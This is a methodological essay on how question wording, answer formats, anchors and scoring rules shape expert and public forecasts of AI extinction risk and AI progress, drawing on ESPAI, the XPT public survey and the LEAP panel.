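In 2023 the team invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answers to those questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

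The complaint about assuming that HLMI will be built applies to only one of the four questions, the one on overall impact. That question has the lowest mean, so the assumption is unlikely to explain the high figures for the others. But it matters when people report the result, because they can easily repeat the probability without mentioning that it is conditional on HLMI being built.

His broader complaint is about suggestion. Being asked for the probability of extinction may make it seem to deserve a few percent, especially to a person who had never considered it, even though the question doesn't presuppose any danger. Respondents can answer 0%, and AI Impacts reports that in 2022 a quarter of them gave that answer for an extremely bad outcome.

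Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it involved speculating about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This is fair criticism of the questions as risk analysis, but a more specific question would not necessarily have produced less alarming answers. The version that comes closest to naming a mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest estimates.

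Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from supporters of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. But question wording can steer answers even if nobody has a motive to steer them, and the way to test for this is the same whoever paid for the survey.

### Grace's reply

Grace responded to such criticisms in the 2025 AI Impacts FAQ. Most of her reply is about who answered the survey rather than how the questions affected their answers.

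She points out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. This is good evidence that skeptics did not quit the survey when they saw the word "extinction". She calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the least concerned 5% had quit and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the direct question.

The 95% completion rate excludes 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. With them included, 2,650 of 3,270 people finished, or 81%. Grace argues that many of the 492 probably left before the third page, where extinction first comes up. The invitation was vague, but it linked to earlier editions, so researchers who followed the links or remembered those editions could work out that the survey would ask about extinction.

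Grace knows of a few people who refuse for Dietterich's reasons. In 2024 the team asked people who did not take part to say why, and two of the twelve who replied mentioned consequences they expected from such research. She thinks refusals based on opinion are unlikely to make up as much as 10% of non-respondents, and says the effect would be small even if they did.

A rough calculation supports her on the second point. In 2023, 15% of those invited responded, and 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. People who refused on principle would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents to bring the overall median below 5%, assuming that they would all have answered below 5% and that the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents. Two in twelve is 17%, but twelve replies from tens of thousands of invitations are far too few to rely on.

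Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who also did not take part, suggested to Scientific American that junior people are more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were underrepresented. This underrepresentation made little difference to the result, since 59% of the highly cited authors who took part gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, nearly the same as the 58% of respondents overall.

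Her best evidence against a sample full of worried people is the group who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Those who had thought a lot about it had a median of 9%. (The paper also contains a table in which 71% of this second group give an extremely bad outcome more than 10%. Another table puts the same group's median for that outcome at 5%, so at least one of the two must be wrong.)

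This makes it very hard to argue that enthusiasts produced the 5%, but it does much less to answer Dietterich. The survey's example of "very little" thought is "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone in that position has to form a view on the spot, relying largely on the question. If the wording steers anybody, it should steer this group most, so their 5% gives some reason to worry that the question suggested the answer.

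Grace also notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. But the list of eleven scenarios also included engineered viruses and a powerful AI system whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe, so these respondents had already read about AI disasters when they reached the overall-impact question.

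The survey showed the list to a random half of respondents, so comparing their answers on overall impact with everyone else's would show whether the list changed them. Grace's reply does not include that comparison, but the data are public and someone could run it fairly quickly.

### What the variants leave untested

The last point in the reply, that the result holds across different versions of the question, is correct. The 100-year version is particularly helpful because a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance over all time. But every version mentions extinction, singles out AI and asks for a percentage.

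A split-sample comparison can't measure the effect of features that all the wordings share, because any shift they cause cancels out. These features could add nothing to the answers or account for nearly all of them, and adding more versions with the same features wouldn't show how much they matter.

All three direct questions include the phrase about disempowerment, so comparing the answers cannot show how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction. Grace acknowledges that this share is unclear and mentions some evidence that it is low. A question about extinction alone could measure it.

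Measuring the shared shift requires a randomly assigned control group whose question lacks the shared feature. Any question about the probability of extinction has to mention extinction, so a control would have to remove one feature at a time. The team could avoid singling out AI by asking for the chance of human extinction from any cause and then having respondents divide it among several causes, including AI. It could test the effect of the example by deleting "e.g. human extinction" from the overall-impact question for half the sample, though some people might then take "extremely bad" to mean something milder.

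A placebo question would test more directly whether the wording itself suggests a risk. Another random group would get the same question about a technology that hardly anyone considers a threat to humanity, such as better batteries. If their median answer were 2% or 3%, much of the 5% for AI could be what people write when a survey asks about extinction. A median of 0% would be evidence against that explanation, but not conclusive, because respondents may dismiss a danger that sounds silly more readily than one they have seen in the news.

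## Percentages against "1 in X" in estimates of extinction risk

ESPAI asks for extinction risk only as a percentage. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in a "1 in X" format instead, the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

### The public survey and its follow-up

The survey accompanied the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, the participants included 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters* (people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments). The institute also put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US.

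It then surveyed the same pool of people again, this time showing them ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning during one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director.

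| Median chance by 2100 | Human extinction | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The estimate for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. By comparison, the experts and superforecasters, whose disagreement got most of the attention, differed by a factor of six on extinction and eight on extinction from AI. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530.

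The public's figure for AI hardly changed as a share of its figure for all causes, going from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the follow-up. People seem to have judged how AI compares with other dangers fairly consistently, while having very little sense of how large any of the dangers is.

The factor of 750,000 compares two medians, so it doesn't measure how far a typical person moved. In the earlier example, five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. If the first three answer 1 in 15 million in the follow-up and the last two repeat their answers as 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, the median falls by a factor of 750,000 even though two of the five haven't changed their minds. The institute could measure the effect better by calculating the change for each person who answered both times.

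### Two changes at once

The follow-up replaced the percentage with "1 in X" and also introduced the examples. Either change could have lowered the answers, and the survey covered only two of the four possible combinations:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not tried |
| "1 in X" | not tried | 1 in 15 million |

The format alone may affect estimates. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express the same low level of worry in both formats may therefore choose a smaller probability when answering as "1 in X". Tiny probabilities are also much easier to write that way. As a percentage, 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%, which few people would type without prompting. However, zero can't be written as "1 in X", so anyone who thinks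 extinction is impossible has to pick an enormous X.

The evidence about the examples is more direct, though Karger gave no figures for it. When the institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thought they might be badly miscalibrated, or might be using the bottom of the list to say that they consider the risk very low. If they were doing the latter, they were choosing a position on the list, and the probability recorded for them depended on which examples the institute had included.

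A two-by-two version of the factorial design suggested for HLMI and FAOL, run on new respondents, would separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. The group given percentages with examples would see the same list, with lightning at 0.0003% and the presidency at 0.00001%. The answers span such a wide range that the effects are best measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the total drop was about 5.9 orders of magnitude. If "1 in X" alone lowered the median by two orders of magnitude and the examples alone by three, the remaining 0.9 would come from combining them. Such an interaction is plausible because people can see from the examples how rare a 1-in-10-million event is, and the format makes such a low probability easy to write.

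Some people in the follow-up may have reconsidered because they had already answered once, and using new respondents would also remove this smaller problem. Two more groups could be added, one shown ten everyday examples, such as coins and dice, and the other ten rare ones. If people use the examples only to learn how "1 in X" works, both groups should give similar answers.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. In 2024 Karger described a large study of low-probability forecasts, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Answers from the first few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger did not know whether the later answers would show the same thing, and the results do not seem to have been published. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues, including Karger, compared probabilities with quantiles, so it does not fill either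 of the empty cells in the table.

### Reference values, sliders and response scales

Randomized experiments on other subjects show how much a number forecasters see can shift their predictions. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) asked 106 people, mostly academics and other researchers, to predict the results of three field trials in development economics. One trial tested whether home visits in Mozambique led more households to get HIV tests. The forecasters made 772 predictions of effect size, which the team expressed in standard deviations (SD) to allow comparison across different outcomes.

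Just before forecasting, each person saw an example with an effect of either 0.1 or 0.3 SD. The average forecast was 0.16 SD after the small example and 0.17 SD after the large one (p = 0.53). Based on the published standard errors, tripling the effect in the example raised forecasts by at most 0.05 SD. It also made no difference whether people answered in standard deviations or the original units, or whether they typed a number or moved a slider.

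Changing the ends of the slider changed the forecasts, which averaged 0.12 SD when it ran from −0.5 to 0.5 and 0.21 SD when it ran from −1 to 1. The whole distribution moved, and only one person using the short slider chose the maximum, so the difference did not come just from cutting off high answers. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that forecasters either treated the ends as a hint about plausible values or anchored on them.

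A larger experiment found the same for inflation. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, recruited 1,301 people in the US in December 2021 and randomly gave them one of 13 response scales. Each person spread 100% among ranges of inflation for the coming year. The standard scale, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses in its own survey, has eight ranges between −12% and 12% and an open-ended range on each side. Some of the other versions added or subtracted the same amount from every boundary:

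| Shift of the scale, in percentage points | −12 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of inflation | −0.32% | 4.31% | 5.56% | 6.59% | 8.15% |

US inflation was 7.2% that month, yet respondents who saw the lowest scale predicted slightly falling prices on average. Part of that result comes from the calculation, because Becker and colleagues treated the scale's single open-ended range above 0% as running from 0% to 8%. They would therefore have recorded a confident forecast of 7% as about 4%. But the average was far below 4%, so many respondents put a good deal of probability on falling prices. Doubling the width of the scale also roughly doubled the uncertainty people expressed, from 3.08 to 6.08 percentage points.

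Becker and colleagues warn that subtracting one year's survey answers from the next year's does not necessarily remove the distortion, because the distortion may change as beliefs move relative to the scale.

People saw the XPT examples before answering, as they did the reference values in the development study. But the XPT list, which runs from a coin toss to the presidency, also marks out a range, as a slider does, and the respondents who picked its lowest number were using it that way. The weak effect of a single reference value is therefore little evidence that a list of ten has a weak effect too.

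### Why events without a base rate may be more exposed

Forecasters have no past record of extinction caused by AI to guide them, whereas a person forecasting inflation can use last month's prices. Karger made a similar point about lightning. Hardly anyone knows the chance of dying from it, but last year's deaths are a good guide to this year's. Without such a record, a respondent has more reason to treat the numbers in the question as information.

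Anchors can also shift small probabilities by much larger factors. Between the lowest and highest inflation scales, the boundaries moved by 24 points and the average forecast moved by 8.5, about 35% as far. The distance from 5% to 1 in 10 million is 5.7 orders of magnitude. If respondents moved 35% of that distance, their answer would drop roughly a hundredfold, to 0.05%. The two kinds of scale are not strictly comparable, but even an anchor of ordinary strength could greatly change an extinction estimate. The actual median fell by slightly more than the full distance, which suggests that respondents near the median may have had almost no estimate of their own.

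Answers given in words point the same way. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* describes an earlier poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which an estimated 66% of the US public called extinction from AI "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities later asked for a percentage chance by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. If views were the same in both polls, at least 16% of the public would call a chance of 15% or more "not at all likely". That figure is only suggestive, because the samples and wording may have differed. As a public example, Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself to *The New York Times* as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

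Avital Morris, writing with the institute, describes a pattern that could produce such answers. People mostly treat the chance of a very unlikely event as zero, but give the event too much weight once somebody asks about it. That would support the complaint that ESPAI suggests a risk merely by asking about it.

### Whether either answer is close to the truth

The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year. A species facing that risk would last more than a billion years on average, which is longer than animals have existed. Humans are more widespread and adaptable than most species, but they have also built nuclear weapons, so the figure looks much too low. Comparing the risk with how long species last can't rule out 5%, because the dangers most people have in mind are new.

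For AI alone there is no fossil record to consult, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason to distrust tiny estimates in general. An argument that a catastrophe is nearly impossible may contain a mistake. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose someone has an argument that AI could never cause extinction, but allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, their overall estimate should be 1 in a million. That is 30 times the public's median for AI, which is 1 in 30 million. Defending an estimate that low requires extraordinary confidence in the argument, which few members of the public are likely to have meant to express.

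Examples can still help when they relate to something people know. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that fewer than one in a million people in the US die from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. Comparing stings with lightning improved her guess, but it is hard to see how lightning deaths would help anyone estimate the risk from AI.

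Researchers can at least test which formats work best on questions where the truth is known. *Eliciting Expectations* (2024) ran such a test with percentage changes, such as investment returns, by showing participants a distribution and asking about it in different ways. Answers were noisy and much too high when participants were asked directly for the average, and more accurate when they built the whole distribution. Participants reported the differences between distributions accurately in every format. This fits the XPT result, in which the public's estimate of total risk fell sharply but AI's share of it stayed at around half.

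Karger proposed testing formats for very small probabilities on known causes of death, then moving gradually toward harder questions, such as the chance that a random person dies from lightning 50 years from now. Morris and the institute planned to use simulated worlds in which the researchers set the true probability, and to check whether forecasters contradict themselves. They also wanted to ask people only whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. These tests could show which format to trust when people estimate the risk from AI, though they would not reveal the true risk.

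### Would experts move as far?

As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the "1 in X" version on experts or superforecasters. In the discussion below the institute's announcement, a staff member writing in a personal capacity said that the size of the effect on the public's estimates had surprised the team. The staff member expected a smaller shift among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public.

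Another commenter agreed but replied that a much smaller effect could still be huge. Superforecasters' estimates might drop by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, and both would still have moved less than the public's. Drops of that size would take the AI estimates from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 for experts. The change in answer format would have almost eliminated the eightfold disagreement between the two groups, which months of debate in the tournament only partly reduced.

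Evidence about specialists gives the staff member's view some support. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 of the tournament's near-term questions, and both experts and superforecasters clearly outperformed the educated public. But accuracy over a few years is only weak evidence that someone can handle one-in-a-million chances consistently, and the forecasters who followed the slider in the development study were mostly researchers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes cancer specialists who also struggled when they had to mark several probabilities on one line labeled 0, 0.5 and 1. They said the scale gave them very little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks for appearance. A frequency format was no easier, because the cancer was too rare for them to picture a hundred patients with the same features.

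The worry about ESPAI is that researchers write 5% when they mean something like 0.0001%. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone with a belief that small who feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. The public medians are compatible with her argument, since the people who wrote 0% or 1% in the first survey may be largely the same people who wrote 1 in many millions in the follow-up. The individual answers would show whether those who wrote 5% also gave far smaller probabilities in the follow-up.

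She also points out that many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and that it would be odd if they really meant tiny probabilities, or if the true distribution had many large values and hardly any around 5%. This is a good argument against dismissing the high answers. It is less convincing as a defense of the median, because the public's percentages must also have included many answers of 5% or more, and their median still collapsed.

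Grace adds that, to her knowledge, the XPT effect has been observed only once, and that the lower answers might be no more reliable than the usual ones. The fossil record supports her point about reliability. Finally, she argues that people who think about a subject for long enough come across other rare events. If such comparisons permanently lowered estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should give lower numbers than other researchers, and they don't. However, those researchers may have thought a lot about AI because they were already concerned about it, and people who discuss the risk in percentages may never have compared it with the chance of being struck by lightning or becoming president.

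## The three-scenario question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A description can anchor a forecast, just as examples of single probabilities shifted the public's extinction estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's next panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is a three-year series of roughly monthly surveys that began in June 2025. Its first survey asked about three scenarios, each with a long description, for "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Critics replied that the scenarios may have influenced the answers and that the 23% was not a probability.

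### The panel and its incentives

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first three surveys. In total, 339 experts completed all the forecasts in at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also took part. Of the experts, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, but giving that group less weight did not meaningfully change the results.

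Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, whatever they predict, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Most LEAP questions state in advance how the institute will determine the outcome. The institute's scoring rules are *proper*, which means people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

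Respondents also see background information and recent figures, which can act as anchors. For the share of US work hours that involve generative AI, they saw a current figure of 2%, and the median expert predicted 18% by 2030. A later version of the source study put the current share at about 4.1%. An expert who expected a ninefold increase would have answered about 37% if shown that figure instead. Nobody knows how many experts reasoned in multiples, but Murphy and colleagues describe the 18% as a more than fourfold rise, when it was a ninefold rise from the figure the experts saw. The team acknowledges that showing everyone the same information makes the forecasts less independent.

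### The question and its scenarios

The three-scenario question is a *metaprediction question*, which asks respondents to predict other people's answers. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The institute plans to ask the panel, or a similar one, to make that choice in December 2030, and the resulting percentages will be the correct answers.

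The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts if an AI system has it at no more than the cost of a human professional and, in most cases, at least as reliably. The descriptions take up about two pages, and these are some of their main elements:

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better than AI |
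| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | AI compresses years of research into months or less |
| Fiction | Decent short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Self-driving cars | None can drive everywhere a person can | Taxis can drive everywhere a person can | Taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
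| Household robots | Slow, in some homes only, and in occasional need of help | As fast as most people, in any US home | Faster than most people, in any home in the world |

On average, experts expected 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario, 49% the moderate one and 23% the rapid one. Superforecasters put the rapid share at 14% and the public at 26%.

### The slow scenario as an anchor

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even the slow scenario, which includes a robot that can load a dishwasher, describes something close to artificial general intelligence. She put the chance of AI gaining those capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view, and she argued that such a high starting point could pull everyone's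 expectations upward. Moderate progress may look like a cautious guess beside a slow scenario this advanced.

Her most concrete evidence was about those robots. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction platform, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots expected a general-purpose one around 2035. However, both forecasts seem to describe a more capable machine than the robot in the slow scenario, which works in some homes, needs a consistent environment and sometimes needs a person's guidance. The dates are therefore better evidence that the moderate scenario was ambitious.

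Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied under Bouchard's post, speaking for himself rather than the institute. He pointed out that a future with less progress than the slow scenario would still match that scenario best, and he trusted the panel to understand this. The team had deliberately left extreme outcomes to other questions, because every added scenario makes the survey longer and tired respondents give worse answers. He also said that some people, unlike Bouchard, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

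This reply shows that skeptics could express their forecast, but it doesn't show that the scenarios didn't influence the answers. In the inflation experiment by Becker and colleagues, the highest scale also had an open-ended range at the bottom, and people who saw it still forecast higher inflation. If LEAP's respondents treated the scenarios as a scale in the same way, they might put about half of the panel in the middle scenario and divide the rest between the other two. The experts' averages of 28%, 49% and 23% are close to that pattern. This could easily be a coincidence, since the designers presumably tried to make the middle scenario the most likely. The superforecasters' 14% for rapid also fits the pattern less well.

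Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, found the answers reassuring. He argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had considered it a high bar. He added that a large framing effect should produce a mismatch with the survey's other questions, some of which allowed for very little progress. Bouchard replied that if the slow scenario had received 95%, someone could have argued that respondents had not been misled by the framing. She is right that answers to one version of a question cannot show how much its wording matters. Comparing them with answers to other questions is a better idea, but those questions cover different outcomes and dates, so a mismatch would be hard to recognize.

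The institute could learn more from a split sample, in which half the panel sees the existing scenarios and the other half sees a set that describes less progress throughout, beginning with AI that hardly improves after 2025. If experts are comparing the descriptions with their own expectations, those who see the second set should assign more probability to its faster scenarios. If their averages stay near 28%, 49% and 23%, they are probably responding to each scenario's position and label.

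Murphy said that LEAP would test the effects of framing. Murphy and colleagues had already tested the forecasting interface's default values and the order of the options, and they planned experiments with question wording. They left the results for a later report, and it is unclear whether the institute has released them. The 2025 report gives results for only one version of the three-scenario question, so the size of any anchoring effect is unknown.

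### A best match can be a poor match

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the results, originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cancer cures. It didn't mention that this scenario only had to be the best match of the three scenarios.

If by 2030 AI outperforms every software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks, but robots still have trouble washing dishes, a panelist could reasonably choose "rapid" even though a good part of that scenario has not happened. One respondent expected almost exactly this, with rapid progress in most areas and moderate progress in robotics. The chance that the rapid scenario is the best match is therefore at least as high as the chance that it comes true in full, and could be much higher.

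The figure for the slow scenario has a similar problem, because "slow" is also the best match for any future with far less AI progress than that scenario describes. In their first version, Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". That description is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which AI can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs and robots can unload dishwashers.

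Murphy accepted this criticism and promised to restore the qualifier. Respondents had seen the words "best matching" in the question, so the mistake affected only the institute's description of their answers, and rewording the report was enough to fix it.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Restoring the qualifier still left the 23% described as a chance, when the experts had predicted a share of votes. The pseudonymous blogger titotal distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse:

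- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked for the percentage. A footnote in the report suggested that the survey had asked about the panel's choice, and the main text presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

An example adapted from titotal shows how much these can differ. For simplicity, it treats slow and moderate progress as one outcome. A respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because some of them are easily impressed. She therefore sees a 23% chance that the share will be 90% and a 77% chance that it will be 20%. What number should she enter?

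That depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores estimates of this kind by squared error, so if she answers x, her expected penalty is

0.23 × (90 − x)² + 0.77 × (20 − x)².

The penalty is lowest when x is the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36.1.

Her best answer is therefore about 36%. If she enters 23%, her actual probability of rapid progress, her expected penalty rises from about 868 to 1,039. Under absolute error, where the penalty is the distance between the answer and the outcome, her best answer is 20%, the median of what she expects, so neither rule leads her to report 23%. The question's text did not name a rule, but referred respondents to instructions about the metrics that the institute might use.

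According to titotal, a respondent's best answer matches her probability only if she is certain that the panel will judge correctly. The two can also match if panelists' mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but there is no reason to expect that they will. For example, if she gave "rapid" a 23% probability, and expected 90% of panelists to choose it when it happened and 3% when it didn't, her best answer would still be 23%.

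The chance of rapid progress implied by the published average answer of 23% depends on how the experts expected the panel to choose. If they all shared her expectations and answered optimally, the implied chance would be only (23 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or about 4%. If they instead expected just 5% of panelists to choose "rapid" wrongly, it would be 21%. If they expected a divided panel, with 60% choosing "rapid" if it happened and 10% if it didn't, it would be 26%.

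Bouchard illustrated this with a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano in Iceland has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so she thought that someone who considered an eruption slightly more likely than not should enter 100%. That would hide how unsure they were. She is right if answers are scored by absolute error. Under squared error, the best answer is the average of 100% and 0% weighted by their probabilities, which equals the respondent's probability of an eruption. Asking about a panel can therefore work well if the event is so obvious that the panel will be unanimous. The AI scenarios are far less obvious, since some people thought in 2025 that the slow scenario had already arrived, while Bouchard thought it almost impossible by 2030.

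All of this assumes that respondents answered the question as written, and at least one did not. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took the survey, said he had misread it and thought he was estimating the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. The question, scenarios and instructions fill about three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the respondents thought they were answering. That seems right, so no formula can turn the 23% into the probability that readers want.

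The wording also undermines a comparison between the public and experts. Murphy and colleagues found that the public expected slower progress than experts on most questions, but they presented the rapid scenario as an exception because the public gave it 26% and the experts gave it 23%. However, the public was predicting how a panel of experts would vote. Someone who expected little progress could still give a high number if they thought AI experts tended to overstate it. When the same survey asked directly about AI's impact by 2040, the public gave a 22% chance that it would match or exceed the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and the experts gave 32%.

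### The case for asking about the panel

Murphy and Ezra Karger, who also worked on the report, gave titotal two main reasons for not just asking the experts how likely rapid progress is. One is that the institute wants to score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a vote has a definite result, which the institute can use to identify good forecasters and award prizes.

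They also trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one member's. Karger imagined a stubborn expert, Bob, who will say that progress was rapid no matter what happens. Bob's own verdict is uninformative, but he may still predict correctly what his peers will say, and the institute can reward him for that accuracy. A commenter on titotal's post added that asking about other people can encourage honesty, because respondents feel less pressure to give an answer that makes them look good.

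These are good reasons to ask a metaprediction question, but not to ask it instead of a direct one. titotal points out that two people can both answer 50% for different reasons. One may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognize it if it comes. The other may have no view about AI and expect the panelists to vote at random.

titotal suggests asking three separate questions: how likely each scenario is, how likely each is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will recognize a scenario if it does happen. The institute could not score the first, but it would show what the experts believe, and the other two would keep some of the benefits of scoring.

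The institute could also catch misreadings by adding a question about what share will choose "rapid" if it does *not* happen. It could then calculate the overall vote share implied by each person's answers and compare it with the share they predict directly. A respondent who gives "rapid" a 23% chance, and expects a share of 90% if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should predict an overall share of about 36%. If she enters 23% again, she has probably mistaken the question about votes for one about probability.

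The institute corrected both the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the problem did not affect the report much, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the main findings could still hold, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions were about broad AI progress.

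Karger's defense is fair for most of the findings but less convincing for the claim that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. That claim relied heavily on the 23% figure. The report also cites the median expert's forecast that white-collar employment will grow by 2% by the end of 2030, but employment could grow even if AI became very capable, for example if companies were slow to adopt it. The claim may well be true, though the evidence for it is weaker than it first looked.

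### Later surveys and AI in late 2026

LEAP planned to start repeating earlier questions in its second year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the first repeated question, in the eighth survey in June 2026, was the one about AI's impact on society by 2040. The same survey asked for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario. This seems closer to asking directly when such progress will happen, but comparing the two surveys cannot show how the 2025 wording affected the answers. They are separated by a year of AI news, so any difference could reflect new evidence as well as new wording.

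The meaning of "rapid" still matters for LEAP's later results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the tenth survey, associates rapid progress with a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

AI has reached at least part of the slow scenario about four years early. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which roughly matches the slow scenario and may be well on the way to the moderate one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an early sign of this: soon after the fourth survey closed in December 2025, AI had beaten the median expert's forecast for a hard programming benchmark.

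These advances are all in work that AI can do on a computer. They are not evidence that a robot can unload a dishwasher in any American home or that a car can drive itself wherever a person can, and the moderate scenario includes both. A panelist voting today would have to weigh software agents that may be close to the moderate scenario against robots that may be well short of it, so two panelists who agreed on every fact could reasonably choose different scenarios.

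For work on a computer, at least, the slow scenario now looks much less ambitious than Bouchard thought in 2025. This doesn't show whether the scenario was an anchor, because an anchor pulls answers toward itself whether or not it is accurate. If the scenarios made skeptical experts expect more progress, they may have made the forecasts more accurate even if the experts learned nothing about AI from them.

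## How the same answers yield different headline dates

The correction to LEAP's 23% changed the description of the result but not the number. In ESPAI, analysts' choices can also change the number after all the answers are in. The published analysis of the 2023 edition gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the same answers gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do every task or occupation by 2048. The two analyses differ in how they fit curves to the answers, how they combine those curves, and which question they lead with.

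### Drawing a curve through three answers

Each respondent supplies three points of a cumulative distribution, and the analyst has to fill in the rest of the curve to make the answers comparable. Half the respondents gave probabilities and the other half gave years, which can't be averaged together. Each edition also counts from its own date, so "within 20 years" meant 2036 in the first edition and 2043 in the 2023 edition.

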